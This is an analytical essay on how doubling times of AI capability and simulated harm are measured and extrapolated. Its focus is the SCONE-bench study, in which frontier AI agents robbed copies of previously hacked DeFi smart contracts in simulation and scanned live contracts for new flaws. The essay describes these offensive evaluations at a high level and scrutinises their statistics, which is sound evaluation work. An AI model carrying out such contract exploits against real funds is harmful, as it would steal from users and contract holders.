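# Short-run doubling times as forecasts of harm from AI

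## What does a doubling time tell you?

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and the research training programme MATS reported that the money AI agents could steal in simulated attacks on blockchain programs had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. Another year at that pace would multiply the amount by about 600, so it matters a lot how we interpret the 1.3-month figure.

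A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double while it grows at a constant percentage rate. Demographers use it for populations and epidemiologists for outbreaks. AI researchers now use it for test results, computing power and the damage that AI systems could do. It summarizes a whole growth curve as a single length of time, but the summary is accurate only while the percentage rate stays constant.

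The blockchain programs in the study are smart contracts, which hold and move funds automatically. Financial services that run on them, such as trading and lending, are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. The researchers had frontier models (the most capable AI models available at a given date) attack copies of contracts that real thieves had already robbed. For the trend, they counted only robberies that happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which their training data contains little or nothing. A model was therefore unlikely to be recalling a theft from its training data.

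### From a growth rate to a doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, its value after t months is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

This is why charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, such as 10. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate, 1/T, in doublings per month. A doubling time of 1.3 months is a growth rate of 0.77 doublings per month, or 9.2 per year.

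To get T from two observations, divide the time between them, Δt, by the number of doublings that lead from the start value to the end value. That number is log₂(end value / start value), which equals ln(end value / start value) / ln 2. So

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(end value / start value)

The study's first and last values give a quick check on its published doubling time of 1.3 months. Simulated theft rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in about a year, a ratio of 920. The natural logarithm of 920 is 6.82 and that of 2 is 0.693, so T = 12 × 0.693 / 6.82, or 1.2 months. This differs slightly from the published figure because the formula uses only two values and a rounded "one year", while the researchers estimated a trend from the results of several models.

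The formula gives a doubling time for any increase between two values, whether or not the growth was exponential. In *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*, Muniz-Rodriguez, Chowell and colleagues (2020) state that the doubling time is constant, and equals ln 2 / r, if the growth rate r is constant. The growth rate in their data was not constant. Confirmed cases in mainland China outside Hubei doubled every 1.8 days on average between 20 January and 9 February 2020, but each doubling tended to take longer as the epidemic went on, so by the end of those three weeks the average overstated the current pace.

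### Twelve months ahead

Because T is in the exponent, modest differences in doubling time produce enormous differences in projections. Five published doubling times for AI and cyberattacks range from 0.7 to 8 months. Two come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tracks AI models' time horizon on cyber tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a stated probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's estimates as 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The other three figures, including the original 1.3 months, concern simulated theft. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.1 months for models before Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since.

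| Doubling time | What doubled | Doublings in 12 months | Multiple after 12 months | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Length of cyber task | 1.5 | 2.8 | 27 months |
| 4.7 months | Length of cyber task | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16 months |
| 1.3 months | Simulated theft | 9.2 | 600 | 4.3 months |
| 1.1 months | Simulated theft | 10.9 | 1,900 | 3.7 months |
| 0.7 months | Simulated theft | 17.1 | 145,000 | 2.3 months |

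When a doubling time is short, rounding it can greatly change the twelve-month projection. Any value from 0.65 to 0.75 months rounds to 0.7, and the ends of that range give twelve-month multiples of about 361,000 and 66,000. Rounding makes little difference at the slow end of the table, where 7.5 months gives a multiple of 3.0 and 8.5 months gives 2.7. More generally, a 10 per cent error in the growth rate changes the twelve-month projection by a factor of 1.1 when the doubling time is eight months, and by a factor of 3.3 when it is 0.7 months.

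These multiples are arithmetic, and none of the sources presents them as forecasts. AISI calls its fitted exponential an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

### Level, units and ceiling

A doubling time gives no information about the starting level. If thefts of $5,000 and $5 million both double every 1.3 months, they reach about $3 million and $3 billion after a year. A difference in level can also mean that one field is years behind another growing at the same rate. The research non-profit METR, which introduced the time-horizon measure, found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, according to a note by one of its researchers on the measure's limits (METR, 2026). A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every seven months, visual computer use would trail software by three to four years.

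A summary of a chart can easily leave out the units. The executive summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that "performance in some areas" doubles every eight months. The body of the report shows that this figure refers to the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time. Similarly, Noda (2026), writing on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden, asks what follows if "exploit capability" keeps doubling every 1.3 months, although Xiao and colleagues had measured dollars.

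The choice of units can even determine whether it makes sense to speak of doubling. Dollars and hours have a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. Celsius doesn't, so twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten, and many composite scores for AI have the same limitation. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index. Scores on that index since early 2025 follow a straight line, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it, while the dollar series grew exponentially over much of the same period. Both results can be correct because growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. A doubling time therefore describes growth only on the scale used to measure it.

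Some metrics have a maximum value. Xiao and colleagues also reported that the share of test contracts AI agents could rob rose from 2 per cent to 56 per cent in a year, which is equivalent to a doubling every 2.5 months. The share cannot double again, and on the same curve it would pass 100 per cent in about two more months.

The dollar series has more room to grow, but it also has a limit. In the May 2026 update, Mythos Preview successfully attacked all twelve contracts in the test and took $35 million. A better model could raise that total only by draining more from each contract, up to what the contracts hold. Cheng and colleagues still saw no sign that the trend had levelled off. But a 0.7-month doubling time implies 145,000-fold growth over the following year, which would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion. Noda puts all the money in DeFi at just over $100 billion, which the projection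 would pass in eight months.

A model can also solve a test before there are enough results to fit a trend. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and that an OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute used it. AISI described its findings as a floor for what the models can do and said it had no evidence that the wider acceleration would slow, but one success on a new test doesn't give a growth rate.

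### Flow, running total and annualised rate

Figures for money and incidents also depend on the period they cover. A flow is the amount in one period, such as a quarter or a year. A running total adds up everything since a start date. An annualised rate takes the amount from a short period and scales it up to a year.

Anthropic's revenue shows how much the doubling time of a quarterly flow can differ from that of a running total. The figures come from two Financial Express articles on the company's stock-market filings, *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, which gives the quarterly flow a doubling time of 5.4 months. The running total for the year rose from $16.29 billion at the end of June to $33.24 billion at the end of September, doubling in just under three months, so it appears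 to grow almost twice as fast. The quarterly flow is the better guide to a change of pace. Its doubling time lengthened from 2.3 months between the first and second quarters to 5.4 months between the second and third, which fits the account of slowing growth by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

If a flow grows exponentially for long enough, its running total approaches the same doubling time. Otherwise, the total can double even when the flow isn't growing. Suppose thieves take $100 million every month. The running total doubles between the first month and the second, again by the fourth, and again by the eighth. Someone who computed a doubling time from the first few months of that total would wrongly report that theft was growing rapidly. Muniz-Rodriguez and colleagues also used a running total, the cumulative count of confirmed cases,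 as is usual for outbreaks.

Fast-growing companies usually quote annualised revenue, or "run-rate", which Fortune (2026) defines as a projection of full-year revenue from a shorter period's sales. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's statements that its run-rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion by 6 April 2026, a doubling time of 1.8 months. A second post by Willison (2026) quotes Reuters Breakingviews on the formula, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times the monthly subscription income. Actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, about half the run-rate at the year's end. The gap is legitimate because sales in the last month of a fast-growing year are far above the year's monthly average, but a chart that mixes the two kinds of figure will overstate growth.

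Annualising works even less well for theft than for revenue, because the amount stolen varies so much from month to month. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a blockchain application for trading cryptocurrencies. Multiplying that by twelve gives an annual figure of more than $1.4 billion.

The simulated-theft series does not fit any of the three forms. Each point is the amount one model took from a set of test contracts, plotted at the model's release date. The points do not add up to a total, and none is a monthly rate of loss.

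### Capability, simulated harm and realised harm

The examples so far belong to three kinds of metric. A capability metric is a score for what an AI system can do in a test, such as AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks. A simulated harm metric is the damage a system could have done in a test environment, such as the $4.6 million from copies of smart contracts. A realised harm metric is damage recorded in the world, such as the $120 million stolen from Balancer.

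These measures can have different doubling times. If harm rises in proportion to task length raised to some power k, and task length doubles every T months, then harm doubles every T/k months. The two doubling times are equal only if k is 1. The length of cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months and simulated theft every 1.3 months, which would make k about 3.6. Nothing in either study suggests that this relation is stable, and for realised harm k might be close to zero if defences improved as quickly as attacks.

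Doubling times vary even more outside cyber security. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists them for twelve AI metrics. The computing power used to train frontier models doubles every 5.3 months, private investment in AI every 27 months and the number of new industrial robots in China every 37 months. Even this list is weighted towards metrics with steady exponential growth, because the researchers chose the twelve from the 158 series, out of 298, that an exponential curve fitted reasonably well.

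The same paper applies a doubling time for one quantity to another. It takes METR (2026) data in which the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. From this O'Neill and colleagues conclude that AI systems become over three times "more capable" each year, and that by 2030 they will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. The arithmetic is correct, since 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, or about seven years at seven months each. But the 5,000-fold growth would be in the length of task that a model completes with 80 per cent reliability. If GPT-4 managed one-minute tasks at that standard, its successor in 2030 would manage tasks of 83 hours, about two working weeks for a person. That would be remarkable, and somebody could check it, whereas "5,000 times more capable" has no unit and can't be tested. O'Neill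 and colleagues add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks, but that caveat concerns how far the measurements generalise and doesn't address the switch from task length to capability.

The METR note says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An assistant with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures are probably more complicated, so each one takes more human labour to fix. Some work is also worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and a horizon measured at 50 or 80 per cent success does not show whether it does. To estimate a research speed-up from task length, someone would have to use records such as usage logs or screen recordings to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

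## How was the 1.3-month doubling of simulated theft measured, and what drove it?

The 1.3-month figure comes from SCONE-bench (the Smart CONtracts Exploitation benchmark), which Xiao, Killian and colleagues built from 405 smart contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025 on the Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base blockchains. Ten AI models tried to rob copies of these contracts, and each model's score was the money it took. A model scores higher when it robs more contracts or takes more of the money in each. The score also depends on how much money the contracts happened to hold, and much of the measured growth came from a few that held a lot.

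### How the test works

The contracts in SCONE-bench come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks on DeFi. The benchmark covers only thefts that exploited a flaw in a contract's program. It excludes thefts in which, for example, the attacker tricked an employee or stole a private key (the secret code that controls an account). The researchers had three language models judge whether each theft was in scope, and reviewed the disputed ones by hand.

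For each contract, the researchers copied the state of the blockchain at a chosen moment and ran the copy in isolation, so that no attempt could affect real money. The model had 60 minutes and received the contract's source code, information such as the contract's balances, some programming tools and a million units of the simulated blockchain's currency. An attempt succeeded if the model ended with at least 0.1 units more than it started with, a threshold that excludes gains from tiny trades. Each model made eight attempts at a contract, and the researchers counted only the best one.

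The number of attempts per contract affects the measured growth rate as well as the scores. Extra attempts helped the newest models less than they helped models from a year earlier. With a single attempt per contract, the older models' scores would have dropped more than the newer models', and growth would probably have looked even faster.

The researchers converted the takings into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Every model gets the same rate for the same contract, so a rise in the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, cannot by itself make a newer model look better than an older one. But it can give one contract more weight than another and make one year's test set look more valuable than the next year's.

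In simulation, the ten models robbed 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51.1 per cent, and took $550.1 million. The trend counts only contracts that were robbed in reality after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which excludes nearly all of that money. The researchers set the cutoff at 1 March 2025 for most models, which left 34 contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a later cutoff, so they counted only the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June for that model. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 between them robbed 19 of the 34 in simulation, or 55.9 per cent, and took $4.6 million.

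The models succeeded no less often on thefts too recent to be in their training data, which suggests that they were not mainly recalling old attacks. The comparison is loose, because the two percentages pool different groups of models and the recent contracts may have been easier. The amount taken per contract differed greatly, averaging $2.7 million across the 207 and about $240,000 across the 19.

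Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a cutoff date doesn't rule out every leak, because smart-contract thefts are public. An agent may also find the answer during a test. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes an experiment in which an agent robbed 10 of 20 contracts on its first run, but it had been looking up the real attackers' transactions.

### Why count dollars?

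Most cyber benchmarks report the share of tasks a model completes. Xiao and colleagues argue that an amount of money is more useful to policymakers, engineers and the public. For most software, however, putting a price on a flaw requires guessing how many people use the program, how quickly its owner would fix it and what an attack would lead to.

One way to put a dollar value on a software flaw is to use the reward a company pays for reporting it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 40 such cases, with rewards between $10 and $30,485. But a thief might have gained far more or far less than the reward from the same flaw. Smart contracts avoid this problem because they hold the money themselves, so a simulation can show directly how much an attacker would get.

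Dollars also capture differences that a success rate misses. From one contract, labelled FPC in the study, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but each result counts as one success. Opus 4.5 took more because it went on to look for the same weakness elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues made dollars their headline measure because attackers care about how much they can take, not how many bugs they find. They call the measure imperfect because a few outliers dominate the total.

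FPC alone accounted for about 95 per cent of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took from all its contracts. The other 12 contracts it exploited yielded roughly $200,000 in total.

### Other doubling times from the same results

Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend and gave an uncertainty band from a bootstrap (repeated refitting to random resamples of the models). Applying the formula for two observations to the first and last values is cruder, but it makes it easy to change one thing at a time and see how the doubling time changes.

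| What grew in about a year | First value | Last value | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken, best result on each contract | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Money taken, Opus 4.5 alone at the end | $5,000 | $3.7 million | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Money taken, without the two richest contracts | $5,000 | $370,000 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Share of contracts robbed | 2% | 55.9% | 4.8 | 2.5 |

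All four rows are calculated from only the first and last values, and none reproduces the researchers' regression. In every row except the second, the last value also pools results from three models, whereas each point in the published trend represents one model.

The third row leaves out FPC and a contract called WebKeyDAO, which together supplied 92 per cent of the $4.6 million. The other 17 contracts brought in $370,000. Removing the two lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.9 months, assuming that the first $5,000 came from neither of them. Over a further twelve months, simulated theft would grow 920-fold at the faster rate and 74-fold at the slower one.

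The starting share of 2 per cent doesn't match any whole number of contracts out of 34. One contract is 2.9 per cent, and from there the share would have doubled every 2.8 months. Either way, the trend probably starts from a single small theft, so the first dollar value is partly a matter of chance. If the earliest success had brought in $22,000, the average for the 17 smaller contracts, the doubling time in the table's first row would be 1.6 months.

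In the table, the total stolen doubled 9.8 times and the number of contracts robbed doubled 4.8 times, so the average amount taken per robbed contract doubled roughly five times. About one of those five doublings came from Opus 4.5 draining FPC more thoroughly. If no model had beaten GPT-5's $1.12 million there, the pooled total would have been $2.2 million, about half as much. The other four doublings came mostly from models robbing bigger contracts, though newer models may also have emptied other contracts more thoroughly.

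Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in dollars to better tool use, error recovery and performance on long tasks. These improvements convincingly explain the number of contracts, and FPC shows that the explanation also applies to the amount per contract. They explain less about the arrival of the big contracts, because that depends on where the money was.

### How one contract can change the trend

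The amounts in SCONE-bench have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large values make up most of the total, so the total moves in jumps. Opus 4.5 scored $3.7 million, but without a single contract, FPC, it would have scored about $200,000. That difference is roughly four doublings, or more than five months of growth at 1.3 months per doubling.

The timing of the jump depends on how hard it is to rob FPC, the richest contract. It may have been too hard for the earliest models, which would have kept the early totals low. If FPC had instead been the easiest contract in the set, and the earliest model had taken the same $1.12 million from it as GPT-5 did, the total would have doubled only twice in the year, or about once every six months. That would be true even if every later model had performed exactly as it did in the study.

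A contract that no model exploits can affect the doubling time just as much. The study's 2025 data include a $9.6 million theft from Resupply, a DeFi service, that no model reproduced. One more success of that size would have tripled the pooled total to $14.2 million and shortened the doubling time in the table's first row from 1.2 months to 1.05.

There is a standard mathematical result behind these examples. Suppose that the probability of a contract holding more than x dollars falls in proportion to a power of x:

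P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. When α is below 1, the total held by n randomly chosen contracts does not grow in proportion to n. It typically grows as

total(n) ∝ n^(1/α)

because a larger sample is more likely to include an enormous contract. If the number of contracts a model can rob doubles every T months, the money it can take then doubles every αT months.

With α = 0.5 and T = 2.5 months, the money doubles every 1.25 months. That almost matches the published trend, without models emptying each contract any more thoroughly. This α is only illustrative, since 19 contracts are far too few to estimate it, and thoroughness did improve, as the FPC result shows. But a dollar total can easily double twice as fast as the number of successes, so the faster figure is not a good measure of how quickly the models' skill is growing. The formula also stops working once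 a model can rob the richest contracts, because no contract holds unlimited money and further successes add comparatively little.

The heavy tail also makes the trend sensitive to cutoff dates, and the researchers changed one of these dates soon after publication. *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (The Block, 2025) reported on 2 December that the agents had exploited 17 of 34 contracts and taken $4.5 million. Gizmodo credited the same result to Opus 4.5 alone. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025) quoted a corrected version on 11 December, which moved Opus 4.5's cutoff later, to June. In that version, Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts and took $3.7 million.

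The correction therefore removed 14 contracts from the model's test, including four it had exploited, and about $800,000 from its score. Most of that money was probably WebKeyDAO's, since the theft there happened in March 2025 and the study's totals imply a value of about $700,000. The published doubling time stayed at 1.3 months because an 18 per cent drop is only 0.3 of a doubling, which is small compared with a rise of nearly ten doublings.

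FPC stayed in the test because thieves robbed it after 1 June. If they had robbed it in May, the test would have excluded it, and Opus 4.5's score would have fallen to roughly $200,000. That is far below the $1.12 million that GPT-5 took from FPC alone, so the newest and strongest model would have looked like a large step backwards.

### Money held and complexity

If richer contracts were also harder to rob, a rise in dollars stolen would at least reflect progress on harder problems. Xiao and colleagues checked this with 48 contracts robbed after 1 January 2025, comparing the money lost with measures of complexity such as the length of the code, the number of functions and how deeply the program nests its instructions. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The time between a contract's launch and the theft was also weakly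 correlated with the loss, at 0.195, or −0.042 on logarithmic scales. They concluded that the loss depends mainly on how much the contract holds when it is robbed.

One of the values behind this analysis looks badly wrong. The study gives Hegic, a DeFi service for trading options, as an example of a simple contract with an extreme loss, which it puts at $104 million. *Hegic Options Protocol*, by the security company Verichains, puts the loss at about $80,000. A $104 million loss would also have been the second-biggest crypto theft of February 2025, yet Immunefi's *Crypto Losses February 2025 Report* (2025) does not include it among the month's major losses, some as small as $400,000.

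A 1,300-fold error can distort a correlation in raw dollars, where one huge value outweighs dozens of small ones. Logarithms reduce the error's influence, so the result for launch dates is probably sound, but the results for complexity need to be recalculated. The 1.3-month trend is a separate result that uses the amounts the models took in simulation and leaves out thefts before March 2025.

The conclusion has support beyond those correlations. The money available limits how much can be stolen, and in one case from the study's other experiment, the same flaw was worth very different amounts at different times.

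### The scan of live contracts

SCONE-bench tests models on contracts with a known flaw. A real attacker would first have to find one, and would also pay for the searches that find nothing. To approximate this, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 examine contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation.

The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts that appeared on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token, had verified source code, had at least one trade in September, and had at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges. Each model made one attempt per contract.

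Each model found two new flaws, and the resulting simulated thefts were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, against average takings of $1.30. The profit was $218, or $109 per flaw.

One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 at the time of the scan. In June, when liquidity for the contract's token peaked, the same flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000. With no extra skill, the model could have taken more than seven times as much, which is almost three doublings.

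Gizmodo quotes a security researcher who called the two findings trivial and accused Anthropic of marketing. The flaws do seem to have been basic mistakes, but at least one made real theft possible. Four days after the AI agent found it, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000. The two findings support the researchers' modest claim that profitable attacks by AI agents were technically possible, but a profit of $218 doesn't show that such attacks were a good business in October 2025.

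The scan took place on a single date, so it gives no growth rate for profits. On the benchmark, though, Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens (the units of text that models process and AI companies charge for) needed for a successful theft fell by 70.2 per cent over four generations of Claude models. An attacker could therefore get about 3.4 times as many successes for the same computing budget as six months earlier, which amounts to a doubling every 3.4 months.

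A chart caption in the study gives a slightly smaller overall fall, 65.8 per cent, and an average of 22 per cent per generation. The average appears to be 65.8 divided by the three steps between four generations. But percentage changes compound, so three successive falls of 22 per cent would reduce the cost by only 53 per cent. The full reduction would take a constant fall of 30 per cent per generation. The error is small here but would be much larger over a longer series.

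### The May 2026 update

For the update, Cheng and colleagues replaced the test contracts with 12 that thieves had robbed after 1 January 2026, which was after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. They could therefore test every model on the same contracts, which removed the problem with Opus 4.5 in the earlier trend, but the test was much smaller.

| | 2025 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
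| Best model | Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview |
| Contracts robbed | 13 of 20 | 12 of 12 |
| Money taken | $3.7 million | $35 million |
| Average per robbed contract | $285,000 | $2.9 million |
| Published doubling time | 1.3 months | 0.7 months since Opus 4.5 |

The two dollar totals cannot form one series because they come from different contracts, and the average theft in the second set was ten times as large. Joining them would give 3.2 doublings between Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, and Mythos Preview, which followed in early April 2026. The resulting doubling time of 1.4 months is close to the original trend only by coincidence, since a different selection of thefts could have produced almost any figure for the same two models. A valid growth rate requires testing older and newer models on the same contracts, as in the update.

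Cheng and colleagues do not state how many models the 0.7-month figure is based on. Their chart covers only Anthropic's models, and they name three from the relevant period when describing the smart-contract test: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. They also tested Opus 4.6 on other benchmarks in the same article. Even if the chart includes Opus 4.6 and one or two other models, the new growth rate is based on a handful of points over four or five months.

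One contract may again have had a large effect on those few points. Mythos Preview took $15 million more than the next-best model, and Cheng and colleagues explain that it was the only model to rob all 12 contracts. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could rob the contract belonging to Truebit, a blockchain computing service. According to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026), the real thief took $26.6 million. If Mythos Preview took about as much, Truebit accounted for 76 per cent of its total, and the other 11 contracts for only $8.4 million.

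The apparent acceleration could come almost entirely from one rich contract, Truebit, that only the latest models could exploit. At 0.7 months per doubling, the 4.4 months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview contain 6.3 doublings. Going from $8.4 million to $35 million takes 2.1 of them. Without Truebit, 4.2 would remain, and the doubling time would be about 1.0 month by this rough calculation, close to the 1.1 months that the update gives for earlier models.

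This depends on how much Mythos Preview took from Truebit, and simulated thefts may not match real ones. For example, if Opus 4.7 was the runner-up, it took about $20 million in all, less than the real thief took from Truebit alone. The calculation also gives no reason to doubt Mythos Preview's ability. The model robbed every contract, including one that no other model robbed in eight attempts. It remains uncertain whether the pace of improvement changed, and by how much.

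The baseline for measuring an acceleration is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues write that their original post found a doubling time of 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5, but the figure in that post is 1.3 months, for a trend that includes Opus 4.5. They may have left out that model, used only Anthropic's models or recalculated the trend on the new contracts. A doubling time of 0.7 months means that growth became 86 per cent faster if the earlier figure was 1.3 months, or 57 per cent faster if it was 1.1.

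### After a perfect score

Because Mythos Preview stole funds from all 12 contracts, a stronger model could get nearly the same score. The researchers could add newer thefts, but they would have to rerun the older models on each new set, and the result would still depend on which contracts held the most money and how hard those were to exploit.

Evidence since May does not settle whether the 0.7-month pace continued. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI described as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. At that pace, simulated theft would have grown sevenfold in the two months after Mythos Preview. Modest gains on other tests do not rule this out, because a small improvement in skill can be enough to exploit one contract that holds a very large sum. The update's 12 contracts could not have shown a sevenfold increase in any case.

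Other smart-contract benchmarks cannot extend the series, because their scores measure different things. EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, reports success rates, and its best model exploited 72 per cent of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *CyberChainBench* (2026) divides the agent's profit by a reference profit for the same incident, so taking the full reference amount earns the same score whether the contract held $20,000 or $20 million. This would prevent a contract like FPC or Truebit from dominating an average just because it held a lot of money, but the average would no longer show how much money was at risk.

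## How uncertain is a rate fitted to a handful of models?

Both doubling times for simulated theft, 1.3 and 0.7 months, come from few models and short periods. A straight line can fit so few points almost perfectly and still leave next year's value uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred. The published uncertainty bands include only part of this uncertainty.

### Fitting the line

Researchers usually take the logarithm of each model's score, fit a straight line to the logarithms against the models' release dates, and invert the slope to get the doubling time. The standard way to fit the line is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. If t is a model's release date and y the base-2 logarithm of its score, then

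slope = (⟨t·y⟩ − ⟨t⟩⟨y⟩) / (⟨t²⟩ − ⟨t⟩²)

where angle brackets stand for averages over all the models. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives the same formula for the early growth of epidemics.

The table gives scores for five hypothetical models, released one every two months. Scores are in doublings above the first model's score, so 2.5 means 5.7 times as much money.

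| Release month | Score (doublings) | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6.3 | −0.3 |

The slope is (19.2 − 13.2) / (24 − 16), or 0.75 doublings per month, which makes the doubling time 1.33 months. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is 0.93, so the trend would look very convincing on a chart.

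The squares of the five gaps add up to 1.8. Dividing by 3 (five models minus the two quantities estimated from them, the slope and the starting level) gives a variance of 0.6 around the line. The standard error of the slope is √(0.6 / 40) = 0.12, where 40 is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average. A 90 per cent interval extends 2.35 standard errors either way. The multiplier would be 1.64 with plenty of data, but it is larger here because three spare observations give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The slope could therefore be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.04 doublings per month, and the doubling time from 0.96 to 2.2 months.

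Over twelve more months, the central estimate is nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. The interval runs from 47-fold to 5,600-fold, counting only error in the slope. A new model's score can also fall above or below the fitted line, as these five do. A prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, must also include this scatter. For a model released at month 20, it runs from 19 to about 20,000 times the last model's score.

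Extra models reduce the uncertainty most if they extend the period covered. With the same scatter, four more models within the same eight months would cut the standard error from 0.12 to 0.10, while four more over the following eight months would cut it to 0.05.

These calculations assume that the gaps are independent and equally variable. Ma points out that least squares implicitly makes such assumptions, and that they may fail in an epidemic, where this week's patients infect next week's. They can also fail for AI models that attack the same contracts.

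### What the bootstrap leaves out

Xiao et al. and Cheng et al. each drew a 90 per cent band around their trend, using a bootstrap "over the set of model-revenue pairs". Each pair is one model's release date and the money it took. Each refit uses a random sample of pairs, drawn with replacement and the same size as the original data, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the fitted lines shows how much the trend depends on which models the researchers happened to test.

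Five models give only 3,125 possible resamples, so we can work through all of them. Just 120 contain all five models, and 305 contain no more than two. For the invented data, the middle 90 per cent of the doubling times run from 1.1 to 1.7 months, and the twelve-month multiples from 128 to about 2,050. The regression formula gave 0.96 to 2.2 months for the same data. The bootstrap interval is narrower because it does not allow for how poorly five points estimate the true scatter. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap can partly correct for this, but neither publication mentions one.

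Every resample keeps the same test contracts, which is a larger omission. FPC, which accounts for most of the money in the 2025 test, is therefore always included. If the researchers had resampled the 34 contracts instead and recalculated each model's total, 36 per cent of the resamples would have left out FPC and 26 per cent would have included it at least twice. Leaving it out lowers Claude Opus 4.5's total by about four doublings. Resampling the 12 contracts in the 2026 test would leave out Truebit 35 per cent of the time. The published bands don't include this variation, so they are too narrow to show how much the results might differ with another set of contracts.

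METR's bootstrap for its time horizons resamples families of related tasks, the tasks within them and the individual runs, but keeps the set of models fixed. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

The estimated doubling time depends partly on which tasks are in the test. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53 others. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. Lower estimates for the early models and higher ones for the later models steepened the fitted line, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR also used somewhat different sets of models for the two fits, but it attributes the change mainly to the tasks.

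Resampling models and contracts together would give a better interval for simulated theft. That requires knowing how much each model took from each contract, which cannot be worked out from the totals on the published charts.

### Where the trend starts

Any bootstrap also treats the start date as fixed. METR's data give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the time horizon would grow 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year. The interval for the 2023 start excludes the other two estimates because it measures uncertainty about the tasks, not about where the trend should begin.

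Later data don't necessarily change the estimate much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) reported a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's figure from January.

In the invented data, the first three models alone give a doubling time of 1.6 months, and the last three give 1.14. Starting the fit later therefore makes growth look 40 per cent faster, although all five points scatter around one straight line. The acceleration that Cheng and colleagues reported after Opus 4.5 could also come from scatter. They don't give separate intervals for the periods before and after that model, so a reader can't tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

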